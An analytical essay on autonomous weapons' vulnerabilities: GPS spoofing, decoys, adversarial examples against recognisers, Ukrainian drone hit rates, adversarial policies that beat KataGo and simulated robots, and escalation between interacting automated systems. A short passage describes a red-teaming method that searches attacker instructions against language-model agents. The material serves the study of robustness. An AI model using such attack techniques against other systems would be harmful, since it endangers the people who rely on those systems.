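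This is reasonable evidence of improvement, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the journalists did not know where the bombs were aimed and the two areas have different landscapes. About 31% of the first area lay outside fields, so its ratio could not have exceeded 3.2 even if every bomb had landed outside them. The second area's ratio of 3.5 is therefore not fully comparable. The bombs also fly to coordinates that people choose, so their accuracy is evidence of how well navigation can survive jamming, but not of how well weapons can recognize targets.

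### False navigation signals

Spoofing means feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real. A navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites, and false signals can make it calculate the wrong one. Like jamming, spoofing interferes with the sensing step, but the spoofed receiver continues to report a position.

Suppose a drone is flying north along its planned route when false signals make its position appear 500 metres too far east. The autopilot turns west to compensate, and the drone ends up 500 metres west of its route while its own records show it on course. Any geographical limits on its attacks shift west by the same distance. If its users had forbidden attacks within 300 metres of a hospital, the protected zone would no longer cover the hospital, and every later step of the cycle could work as designed and still lead to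 an attack on it.

Software can look for spoofing by comparing the satellite position with the inertial estimate. A sudden jump of a kilometre would be easy to detect, but a gradual shift is harder because the inertial estimate becomes less certain over time. With the accelerometer in the table, a disagreement of 18 metres after one minute could be sensor error, and so could a disagreement of 1.8 km after ten minutes. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct their inertial estimates, so an undetected false signal can corrupt the estimate used to check for spoofing.

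Map-matching offers a more independent check. An antenna with several elements can also help detect false signals, because they may all come from the direction of one transmitter, while real satellite signals come from all over the sky. A drone that tracks its target by camera doesn't need coordinates for the final approach, but it could still select the wrong target if spoofing had brought it to the wrong area.

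### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys and camouflage affect the identification step. A decoy is a false target, such as a dummy tank or a transmitter that imitates a radar, and camouflage makes a real target look like something else or blend into its surroundings. In both cases, the sensor may accurately measure the shape or radio emission that the enemy has chosen to present.

Decoys lower the share of attacks that hit real targets. For example, a recogniser might flag 95% of tanks and 60% of dummy tanks. In an area with ten tanks and thirty dummies, it would flag on average 9.5 tanks and 18 dummies. If a weapon attacked everything the recogniser flagged, only about 35% of its attacks would be on real tanks. Commanders may not notice the error afterwards, because a burning dummy can look like a destroyed tank, and they may then think that the enemy has fewer tanks left than it does.

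Another kind of sensor sometimes exposes a decoy. Skydio's newer drone has a thermal camera that can show whether a vehicle was recently active. An enemy can restore the deception by heating the decoy, though this makes it more expensive. Successful camouflage leaves even less to check, because the weapon detects nothing and so has no uncertain identification to report.

Camouflage can endanger civilians as well as protect soldiers. If the enemy disguises military vehicles as civilian lorries, engineers can adjust the weapon's recogniser to flag more lorries, but the weapon will then attack more genuine civilian lorries. If they don't adjust it, the weapon will miss the disguised vehicles. Better sensors could reduce both errors, but with the same sensors, reducing one increases the other.

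CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But it also lists camouflaged targets among the problems that still limit the technology, and says engineers must keep retraining their models as Russian methods change. Both can be true if the software learns to recognise known decoys but can be fooled by new ones until it is retrained. The favourable claim is based on interviews, some with companies that sell the software, so it gives little idea of how often a new decoy works.

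### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model misreads it. A good dummy tank would fool many people too, but a bus with an adversarial pattern on it still looks like a bus to a person. Attackers look for the pattern by using the model's loss, $L$, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low score. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

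$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, for instance by capping how much any pixel can change.

Such small changes can work because an image has so many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains about 150,000 numbers. If an attacker nudges each number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up. Random noise of the same size raises the loss through some numbers and lowers it through others, so most of its effects cancel out. If every number mattered equally, the attacker's change would have nearly 400 times the typical effect of the noise. A recogniser can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise, as in a grainy picture, and still fail when an attacker makes a change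 too small for a person to see.

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) brought two well-known image-recognition errors into the debate on autonomous weapons. One network labelled school buses as ostriches after slight changes to the pictures, and another labelled a turtle as a rifle. The second error is more worrying in a weapon, because a machine that mistook a bus for an ostrich would probably leave it alone. An enemy might use the first kind of error to hide its vehicles, and the second to make a weapon attack civilians or its own side.

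The bus experiment was a digital attack, which changes the numbers in an image file. To do this to a weapon in flight, an attacker would need access to the data between its camera and its recogniser. A physical attack changes the object or the light that falls on it, so the attacker needs no such access but has less control over the resulting image. The same pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different lighting. Researchers therefore look for a pattern that raises the average loss over a range of viewing conditions $T$:

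$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\big[L(t(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

Each $t$ stands for one combination of distance, angle and lighting, and $t(x+\delta)$ is the image the camera would record. The maximum is usually lower than in a digital attack because a pattern that works well from one side may be useless from another.

Physical attacks have nevertheless succeeded. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit. This worked in every photograph in their stationary test, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees, and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. Amoroso and colleagues describe a later experiment in which light from a cheap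 projector, hardly noticeable to people, made a system read a stop sign as a 30 mph limit.

These success rates come from tests on road signs and do not show how often an attack on a weapon's image-recognition software would succeed. Ukrainian guidance systems lock on to vehicles from 500 metres or more, about 40 times the longest distance in the sticker test. With the same camera, the stickers would cover about 1/1,700 as many pixels at that distance, and their details would disappear. A larger pattern might still work, or a small one might disrupt tracking once the drone came close. Attackers also do best when they have a copy of the model, which is one reason Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on drones that the enemy may capture.

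A confidence score gives little protection, because an attacker can search for a change that produces a wrong label with a high score. Attackers can also make the software's explanation of its answer misleading. Amoroso and colleagues describe an altered picture of a truck that a classifier still labelled correctly, although the explanation attributed the label only to the cloudy sky. They wrote in 2022 that no patch could prevent altered inputs from fooling deep learning systems, because the weakness lies in the method itself. Engineers can reduce the weakness by training systems on such inputs, but this does not guarantee protection against kinds of alteration missing from the training data.

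A person looking at the same scene would not make these particular mistakes, so Amoroso and colleagues regard human control as a fail-safe that limits the harm when the machine fails. But a remote operator needs a working link to exercise that control, so an enemy who both jams the link and alters a target's appearance could achieve more than by doing either alone.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine are only partial evidence of how well autonomy copes with jamming, because most of the drones they describe do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. With terminal guidance, a pilot finds a target, decides to attack it and locks on, and software then steers the drone for the final approach. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published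 that June, likewise described Ukrainian and Russian drones with limited machine-learning functions, such as navigating without satellites and locking on to a target.

| Drones | Reported result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% succeed | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| FPV drones with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% succeed | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
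| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% succeed | Military units and companies, to CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% succeed | Military units and companies, to CSIS |
| Terminal guidance on a test range, 2026 | 6 of 7 makers passed | Ukraine's defence ministry |

There is good physical reason to expect a large gain. If a drone locks on from a kilometre away and the jammer reaches only 300 metres, the pilot has already chosen the target before the link fails. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes a video in which this happened and the drone hit its target. However, Serhii Sternenko, the volunteer who published the video, was raising money to buy more of these drones, so he had a reason to choose a success.

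The rise in success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is hard to check because nobody has published the number of flights behind it. CSIS says that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the figure. Their agreement is some evidence, but some of them sell the technology, and others may have been repeating a figure they had heard. CSIS also says that guided drones need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form, since a success rate of 12% implies about eight attempts and a rate of 75% implies between one and two.

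The gain from autonomous navigation also depends on the comparison. A success rate of 75% is about five times a 15% baseline, but slightly less than double the 40% that skilled pilots achieve. Units that received the new drones may also have used them on easier targets or given them to better crews. The 10–15% figure reflects all causes of failure, including bad weather, pilot error and terrain that blocks the signal, so it does not measure the effect of jamming alone.

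It is also unclear from the interviews whether the 70–80% figure is a share of all drones launched or only of those that locked on to a target. If 40 of every 100 guided drones crash or find no target before they can lock on, and 75% of the remaining 60 hit, the success rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but only 45% of those launched.

A test range allows a more controlled comparison. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a September 2026 trial that the ministry ran with Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems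 for purchase.

This shows that several firms can build working terminal guidance, but the result is consistent with a wide range of hit rates. If a drone hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, it passes with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. At a hit rate of 75%, about 84% of manufacturers would pass, which is close to the actual result. But if all seven had a hit rate of only 60%, there would still be a 23% chance of at least six passing. The ministry's account also mentions no jamming or decoys, so the trial tested the drones' steering without the countermeasures they were built to overcome.

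Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has tested other FPV drones under electronic warfare at ranges of up to 25 km. The ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* reported that "certain models" from eight manufacturers completed the full cycle of tests. Sternenko, by then an adviser to the defence minister, was promoting this type of drone. The result is encouraging, but "certain models" is too vague to give a success rate.

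The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between the start of 2026 and September. This probably reflects a real expansion, but the number of successful strikes rises when an army launches more drones, even if the proportion that hit stays the same. The figure is better evidence of how widely Ukraine uses terminal guidance than of how well it works.

### Whether autonomy is better than a jammed pilot

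Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that a weapon does not have to perform perfectly to be worth using. A drone whose link has been cut may have no chance of hitting a moving vehicle, so even a mediocre guidance system would improve on it. The Ukrainian figures are all uncertain, but they consistently support this argument, and the geometry of lock-on explains why terminal guidance should help. Despite their weaknesses, autonomous systems do not always perform worse than human pilots in a hostile environment.

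Drones can also withstand jamming while a person stays in control. Some unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly, so the pilot needs no radio signal that the enemy could jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50 km spool of cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, whereas a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law told CSIS that its terminal guidance module costs about $50 to $100. The Kyiv Independent also reports that Ukraine relies on cable much less than Russia does, so the National Guard may not be typical of Ukrainian forces. The choice between cable and autonomy depends partly on the price of cable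 for short attacks, but cable is impractical for much longer ones.

With terminal guidance, a drone keeps steering towards its target even if a jammer or a hill cuts the link after lock-on. The two- to three-second delay in some video links, during which a vehicle at 64 km/h moves about 35 to 55 metres, also matters less. Less experienced soldiers can use the drones too, because training on the autonomous functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS. These are all improvements in steering towards a target that a person has already chosen.

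If the software also chooses the target, the weapon can mistakenly attack a decoy that a pilot would have recognised, or a civilian vehicle in unfamiliar surroundings, and nobody may be able to correct the error. The Ukrainian success rates are good evidence for autonomous steering but much weaker evidence for autonomous target selection, because pilots still selected the targets for most of the drones.

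The success rates also combine all failures, although some are much worse than others. Suppose 100 piloted drones hit 15 targets and two wrong objects, and the rest crash harmlessly. If 100 autonomous drones hit 75 targets and five wrong objects, they make more than twice as many wrong attacks per launch but half as many per target hit. An army that launched only enough of them to destroy the same number of targets could therefore cause less harm overall. If the autonomous drones hit 15 wrong objects instead, they would do worse by both measures. Hit rates can't distinguish between these cases because they don't include the number of wrong attacks.

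The distinction matters more as drones fly farther. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes Ukrainian attack drones with ranges of 30 to 200 km that use AI to home in on targets partly by themselves. It argues that these drones have begun to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour and will require complex, expensive new countermeasures. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert warns that a system error during a 200 km autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. At 150 km/h, such a flight would last 80 minutes, whereas terminal guidance after a pilot has locked on lasts a few seconds.

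As more drones become able to finish an attack without a radio link, the enemy has more reason to use decoys, camouflage and smoke, which do not work by breaking that link. Texty.org.ua journalists saw the accuracy of Russian bombs fall slightly between May and July 2026, and thought Ukrainian jammers might be adapting to the new antennas. Russian forces put the same kind of pressure on Ukrainian guidance systems, so the 70–80% success rate that interviewees reported by early 2025 may no longer apply.

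## Opponents that learn a weapon's behaviour

Jamming and decoys do more harm when the enemy knows how a particular weapon reacts to them. An enemy who has learned how a weapon behaves can deliberately choose the conditions in which it performs worst, instead of relying on chance. Suppose a weapon fails in fog, which covers the area one day in twenty. If enemy convoys move on random days, fog protects 5% of them. If the enemy notices the weakness and sends convoys only on foggy days, fog protects all of them.

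### Average performance and the best response

Let $\pi$ be the weapon's policy, meaning the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, and let $o$ be an opponent's way of acting. $V(\pi,o)$ is the weapon's performance against that opponent. An ordinary test draws opponents from a fixed distribution, $D$, and estimates the average:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,[V(\pi,o)]$$

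An opponent's best response is whatever way of acting makes the weapon do worst. If $O$ is the set of everything the opponent can do, performance against the best response is

$$V_{\text{BR}}(\pi)=\min_{o\in O}V(\pi,o)$$

A weapon's worst-case performance can't be higher than its average performance and may be far lower. The worst case assumes an enemy who knows the weapon's policy completely and wants only to make the weapon fail, so results against a real enemy will often fall between the two figures.

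A hypothetical automated guard can watch only one of two routes at a time. It stops 90% of attackers on the route it watches and 20% on the other. One version always watches route A, and another picks a route to watch at random for each attacker.

| Guard | Attackers choose at random | 80% of attackers take route A | Attackers have learned the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watches route A | 55% stopped | 76% stopped | 20% stopped |
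| Picks a route at random | 55% stopped | 55% stopped | 55% stopped |

If attackers choose a route at random, each guard stops 55% of them, the average of 90% and 20%, so a test in which attackers don't adapt would give the guards the same score. Such a test could even favour the guard that is easier to beat. If 80% of the test attackers took route A, perhaps because it was shorter, the guard that always watches route A would score much higher, even though attackers who knew its habit would all take route B.

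Opponents could learn the first guard's habit quickly. If they tried each route once, they would have a 72% chance of failing on route A and getting through on route B, and a 2% chance of the reverse. Against the second guard, both routes are equally good, so they would learn nothing useful from more attempts.

An even split is also the best the guard can do against attackers who know its policy. If it watches route A with probability $p$, it stops a share $0.2+0.7p$ of attackers on route A and $0.9-0.7p$ on route B. Informed attackers take the route with the lower figure. At $p=0.7$ they would take route B, and the guard would stop 41% of them. The two figures are equal only at $p=0.5$, where the guard stops 55% of attackers on either route. A policy's exploitability is the best result any policy could guarantee minus the result that policy gets against a best response. It is 35 percentage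 points for the guard that always watches route A and zero for the one that chooses evenly.

Nobody can calculate a program's worst-case performance exactly for a very large game, let alone a battle. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed estimating it by training a second program to beat the first and measuring how well it succeeds. The true worst case is at least as bad as the first program's result against this opponent. If the search finds no opponent that beats the program, a better search still might.

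### Simulated robots

An adversarial policy is behaviour that researchers find by searching for ways to make a particular trained system fail. Unlike an adversarial example, it uses only moves open to any opponent. The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, or practice against copies or earlier versions of the same kind of agent. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attackers had black-box access, so they could watch the runner in as many games as they liked but couldn't inspect its network. The runner's policy was frozen, which made the attack much easier because the attackers could treat the runner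 as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a way to beat it.

The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal one, although it had less than 3% as much practice as the runner. It never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, so the sight of the blocker's body was evidently causing the failure. Hiding the position also made the runner do worse against the normal blocker.

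The researchers tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner, using one blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of games, which is good evidence that an adaptive opponent is more of a threat than an unfamiliar one. In a penalty shoot-out game, however, random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of games, so some of those victims were fragile even without an attack. In a sumo game, where falling over loses at once, the adversary beat two of its three victims less often than normal opponents did.

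Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated their search against the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. Retraining also made the runner worse against normal opponents. A runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play them competently, and one trained against both lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games instead of 48%.

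### KataGo and the attempts to defend it

These robots were not very good at their games, which left open whether a stronger player would have such weaknesses. To find out, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not read the numbers inside it. They trained their adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

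KataGo searches ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it considers. At 4,096 positions per move it is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, so anyone monitoring that estimate would have had no earlier warning.

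The adversary was a poor player that lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw that ordinary use had not exposed in the three years since KataGo's release, even though many enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program.

A narrow rule against early passing stopped an earlier adversary that had tricked KataGo into passing its turn too soon. That adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The ring attack has been much harder to remove. KataGo's developers began adding positions from it to the training games in December 2022, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested this defence and two others. The table gives the win rates of ring attacks that the two research teams trained or retrained against each version.

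| Program attacked | Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on positions from the attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Specially trained version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
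| New Go program | A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, and more search generally makes the victim harder to beat, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. But every defended program still lost often to a weak player using a trick that people can easily learn to counter. The last row makes it unlikely that the flaw comes from KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake.

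The defences gave some protection. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them once they were known. The attacker still had an advantage because it could respond to the finished defence and needed only one method that still worked.

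### Results since 2025

More recent attacks need less contact with the victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task and affect the victim only through their shared surroundings. The attackers did not control the environment or know the victim's score, and the bystanders saw only part of the scene. The bystanders reduced trained agents' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. A further comparison on two of those maps found an average reduction of 80%.

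These effects are large, but they come from a preprint and from simulations with simple rules. If they carry over to war even partly, a vehicle could disrupt a weapon by the way it moves, without ever attacking anybody. The weapon's users could not solve this by attacking every vehicle that got in the way, since most would belong to civilians.

Language-model agents can face the same kind of search. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) describes an attacker that plays economic games against a fixed agent, tries many variations of its own instructions and keeps those that earn it the most. The attacker needs to know only its profit from each game, not how the agent works.

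Some researchers hope to remove these weaknesses by training an agent against a pool of varied opponents, instead of only the latest copy of itself as in ordinary self-play. In *AgilePE* (2026), which trains simulated drones to chase and evade one another, ordinary self-play stalled because the evader failed to find a good defence against the pursuer. Training against a pool of past opponents made the drones less likely to forget how to handle earlier tactics. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) likewise uses a changing pool of opponents for simulated combat beyond visual range. *AgilePE* tests its drones against one another and against scripted opponents, which is an easier test than facing a new opponent trained to beat the finished drone.

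*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the results of this harder test in a two-player game. Nearly all the agents that had learned against adapting opponents were harder for exploiters, which were trained against frozen agents, to beat than an agent trained in single-player mode. Even so, against agents trained with IPPO, one of the compared methods, the exploiter succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other.

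It is less clear that elaborate schemes for choosing opponents are worth the effort. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exact exploitability in five large games that were still small enough to allow it. Over 7,000 training runs, three families of specialised methods did no better than simple, general ones. The two findings are compatible, because practice against an adapting opponent could help a great deal even if the method of choosing opponents matters little. Both concern games with fixed rules, where the designers know every possible move.

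### From games to weapons

Peter Eckersley applied this concern to the armed forces early on, in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He warned that agents trained by reinforcement learning could misbehave badly in conditions they had not trained for, including conditions an adversary had deliberately created. He advised militaries to keep machine learning away from target selection for the time being. The experiments support his warning, but several of their conditions would be hard to reproduce in war.

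The largest difference between these experiments and war is how much practice the attacker gets. Peng and colleagues needed about two million rounds to train two bystanders on one StarCraft map, far more encounters than anyone would have with a real weapon. An enemy would instead need to capture a weapon and run its software, or build an accurate simulation of it. Encryption makes it harder to run captured software. An attacker who trains in a simulation faces a distribution shift, so a trick that works there may fail against the real weapon. The adversary trained against KataGo had a similar difficulty with other Go programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

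People transferred the trick much better than the software did. One of the KataGo researchers, an expert player, studied records of the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. Other players have used the trick against several other leading programs. An enemy could therefore find a weakness in a copy of a weapon or in a related system, and its soldiers could adapt the attack to the real weapon. An enemy can exploit simple habits without a copy, as the two-route guard shows.

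An enemy might also do much of its learning beforehand, by practising against other opponents. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program against a varied pool of flawed players and let it take earlier hands into account. It exploited weak play even by kinds of opponent it had not met in training, without doing worse against opponents who played close to perfectly. Poker has known rules and a program can easily play many hands, so this result is only weak evidence of what an army could do after observing a few dozen attacks.

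Failed experiments are also more dangerous in war, because a crew that tests a drone's reactions may die, whereas a Go program that loses can start another game. The KataGo adversary lost to amateurs because its strategy worked badly against anyone without KataGo's flaw. A manoeuvre that confuses an autonomous weapon might similarly expose the enemy to nearby soldiers or a different kind of weapon. Mixed forces could therefore make such flaws riskier to exploit, though none of the experiments tested this.

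In other respects, Go should have been easier to defend than a weapon. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because an attacker has few legal moves and the program is far better than any human. Go also has no hidden information, bad weather or bystanders. If developers could not protect a Go program from a specific trick they knew about, weapon developers have little reason to expect that good average performance will protect a weapon from tricks they have never seen.

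Weapons with simple inputs may be harder to exploit. In Gleave and colleagues' sumo games, adversaries did much worse with four-legged robots than with humanoids, which have more joints for the victim to observe and the adversary to position. This evidence comes from only a few games, but an enemy probably has less influence over a weapon when it controls few of the weapon's inputs. An air defence system that tracks a rocket's path gives an enemy less to manipulate than a drone that interprets a street. An enemy could still exploit the air defence system's habits, because exploiting a fixed rule doesn't require a neural network.

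### The conflict between predictability and exploitability

For Scharre, the first part of effective control is that users know what a weapon will do, but he also warns that an enemy can exploit any behaviour it can predict. He calls this behavioural hacking. The enemy creates a real situation in which the system's normal response serves the enemy, without breaking into the system or sending it false data. Scharre's example is a London trader whom the US Justice Department charged with market manipulation in 2015. He thinks the trader may have exploited the predictable reactions of other traders' algorithms.

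Radar crews who know that Harpy attacks only transmitting radars can switch theirs off until it has left or run out of fuel. But they cannot use their radar in the meantime, which may be all that Harpy's users wanted. Predictable behaviour is therefore not always a disadvantage, since even the enemy's best response may help the weapon's users.

A weapon can easily be unpredictable to its users without being secure against an enemy. The failures of the Go program KataGo surprised the people who knew it best, yet its opponent could cause them in nearly every game. An enemy who has studied one situation closely may predict a weapon's response to it better than a commander who has read only the average test results.

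Defenders of autonomy can reply that users need to know only the limits of a weapon's behaviour, while the enemy needs to know each choice. A commander could fix the area, the duration and the permitted types of target, and let the weapon vary its route and timing within them. The random guard supports this reply, because its commander knows that it will stop about 55% of attackers whatever they do, and could publish the guard's probabilities without lowering that figure. Police at Los Angeles International Airport applied the same idea in 2007, when they began using a program called ARMOR to randomise checkpoints and dog patrols, with more attention to the more important places.

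Random behaviour helps when a weapon is choosing among options that are all acceptable. A drone can choose at random whether to approach from the north or the east, but it must not decide at random whether a bus is a military vehicle. Much of what an enemy would want to exploit is in decisions like identifying targets, where users need the same correct answer every time. Randomness also does not hide mistakes. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked already chose their actions partly at random, but the adversaries still beat them because all the actions they were likely to take were bad in the positions the adversaries created.

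Even the random guard is safe only if its designers have listed every route. Suppose there is a third route, through a drain that neither guard can see into, where each guard stops only 5% of attackers. Once attackers find the drain, both guards' success rates fall to 5%. The commander's promised 55% applied only to the first two routes. KataGo's developers were in a similar position before 2022, since they had no reason to suspect that rings of stones were a special case.

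An enemy can also learn the limits placed on a weapon. If it never attacks within 300 metres of a hospital, the enemy can park vehicles 200 metres away. Armies accept this disadvantage when their own soldiers obey such rules, and it would be a poor reason to remove the rule from a machine. But a soldier who sees a launcher firing from beside the hospital can ask for new orders, while an autonomous weapon without a communications link will keep to its limits for the whole flight.

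Unpredictable choices can also reduce performance when the enemy has not adapted. In the example where 80% of attackers take route A, randomising the guard lowers the share of attackers stopped from 76% to 55%. A commander might sensibly use the fixed guard for a single night and the random one for a month, because attackers have more chances to learn a pattern that lasts longer.

Changing a weapon's software from time to time would make its behaviour harder for the enemy to learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update while opponents are trying to learn how to beat them. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally freeze a model once they have checked it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An updated weapon may also no longer behave as its users have learned to expect. Engineers can reduce these risks by keeping the area, time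 and target limits in separate software that the updates do not touch. Those limits would still hold after an update, but users would know less about how the weapon will act inside them.

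## Interaction between autonomous systems

Even when no enemy is trying to make them fail, autonomous systems can produce an outcome that nobody wanted while each does exactly what its designers intended. This can happen when the systems are part of one another's task environment, so that one system's action changes what another does next, and that response changes what the first does. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a group of interacting systems that nobody designed into any single system, so testing each one alone will not reveal it.

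### How an exchange grows

In the simplest model, two sides take turns. Each answers the other's last action with an action of the same kind, multiplied by a fixed factor. The action could be a number of missiles fired or a price. If $a_n$ is side A's action in round $n$, $b_n$ is side B's reply, and $k_A$ and $k_B$ are their factors, then

$$b_n=k_B\,a_n,\qquad a_{n+1}=k_A\,b_n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_n=(k_Ak_B)^n\,a_0$$

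The exchange grows if the product of the two factors is more than 1 and dies away if it is less than 1.

| A's factor | B's factor | Product | Size of A's action after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 times the first |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.66 times the first |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 6.2 times the first |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 times the first |

Restraint by one side may not prevent escalation. In the third row, A always answers with 20% less than it received, but the exchange still grows sixfold because B answers with 50% more. Escalation can also happen without either side being aggressive. Two sides that intend to respond exactly in kind, with factors of 1, would produce the last row if each overestimated the other's actions by 10%, which might look like a prudent allowance for poor sensors.

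The model also requires a first action, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero. Two systems that only respond will take no action until something triggers one of them. A false alarm could do this, so a mistaken identification can have far greater consequences than the single shot it causes.

### A textbook for $23 million

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the prices change. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

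Each seller's pricing rule made sense alone. One kept profnath's copy slightly cheaper than bordeebook's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have a copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order. If so, it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed to charge much more.

The product of the two factors is 1.2684, so both prices rose by nearly 27% each round. On the day Eisen's laboratory first noticed, the dearer copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The number of rounds from there to the peak is

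$$n=\frac{\ln(23{,}698{,}655.93\,/\,2{,}198{,}177.95)}{\ln(1.270589\times 0.9983)}\approx 10.0$$

Ten rounds of the formula give a price within $50 of the actual peak, so the two rules explain almost all of the rise. After somebody noticed, the price of the more expensive copy fell to $134.97. Starting from that price, it would have taken 51 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

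Testing either program against a fixed price would not have revealed the problem. If a rival copy had stayed at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, however long the test ran. Either seller could have stopped the spiral alone by setting a maximum price. If profnath had capped its price at $500, bordeebook would never have charged more than about $635.

### Enemies, allies and swarms

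Armies keep their software secret from the enemy, so two opposing weapons may first interact in a crisis. Each side knows its own factor, the ratio of the force it returns to the force it receives, but not the other's. To be sure that an exchange won't grow, a side must keep its factor below 1 divided by the largest factor the enemy might use. If the enemy might answer every attack with twice as much force, the side must answer with less than half the force it receives. An enemy who learned of this restraint could exploit it, as with any known policy.

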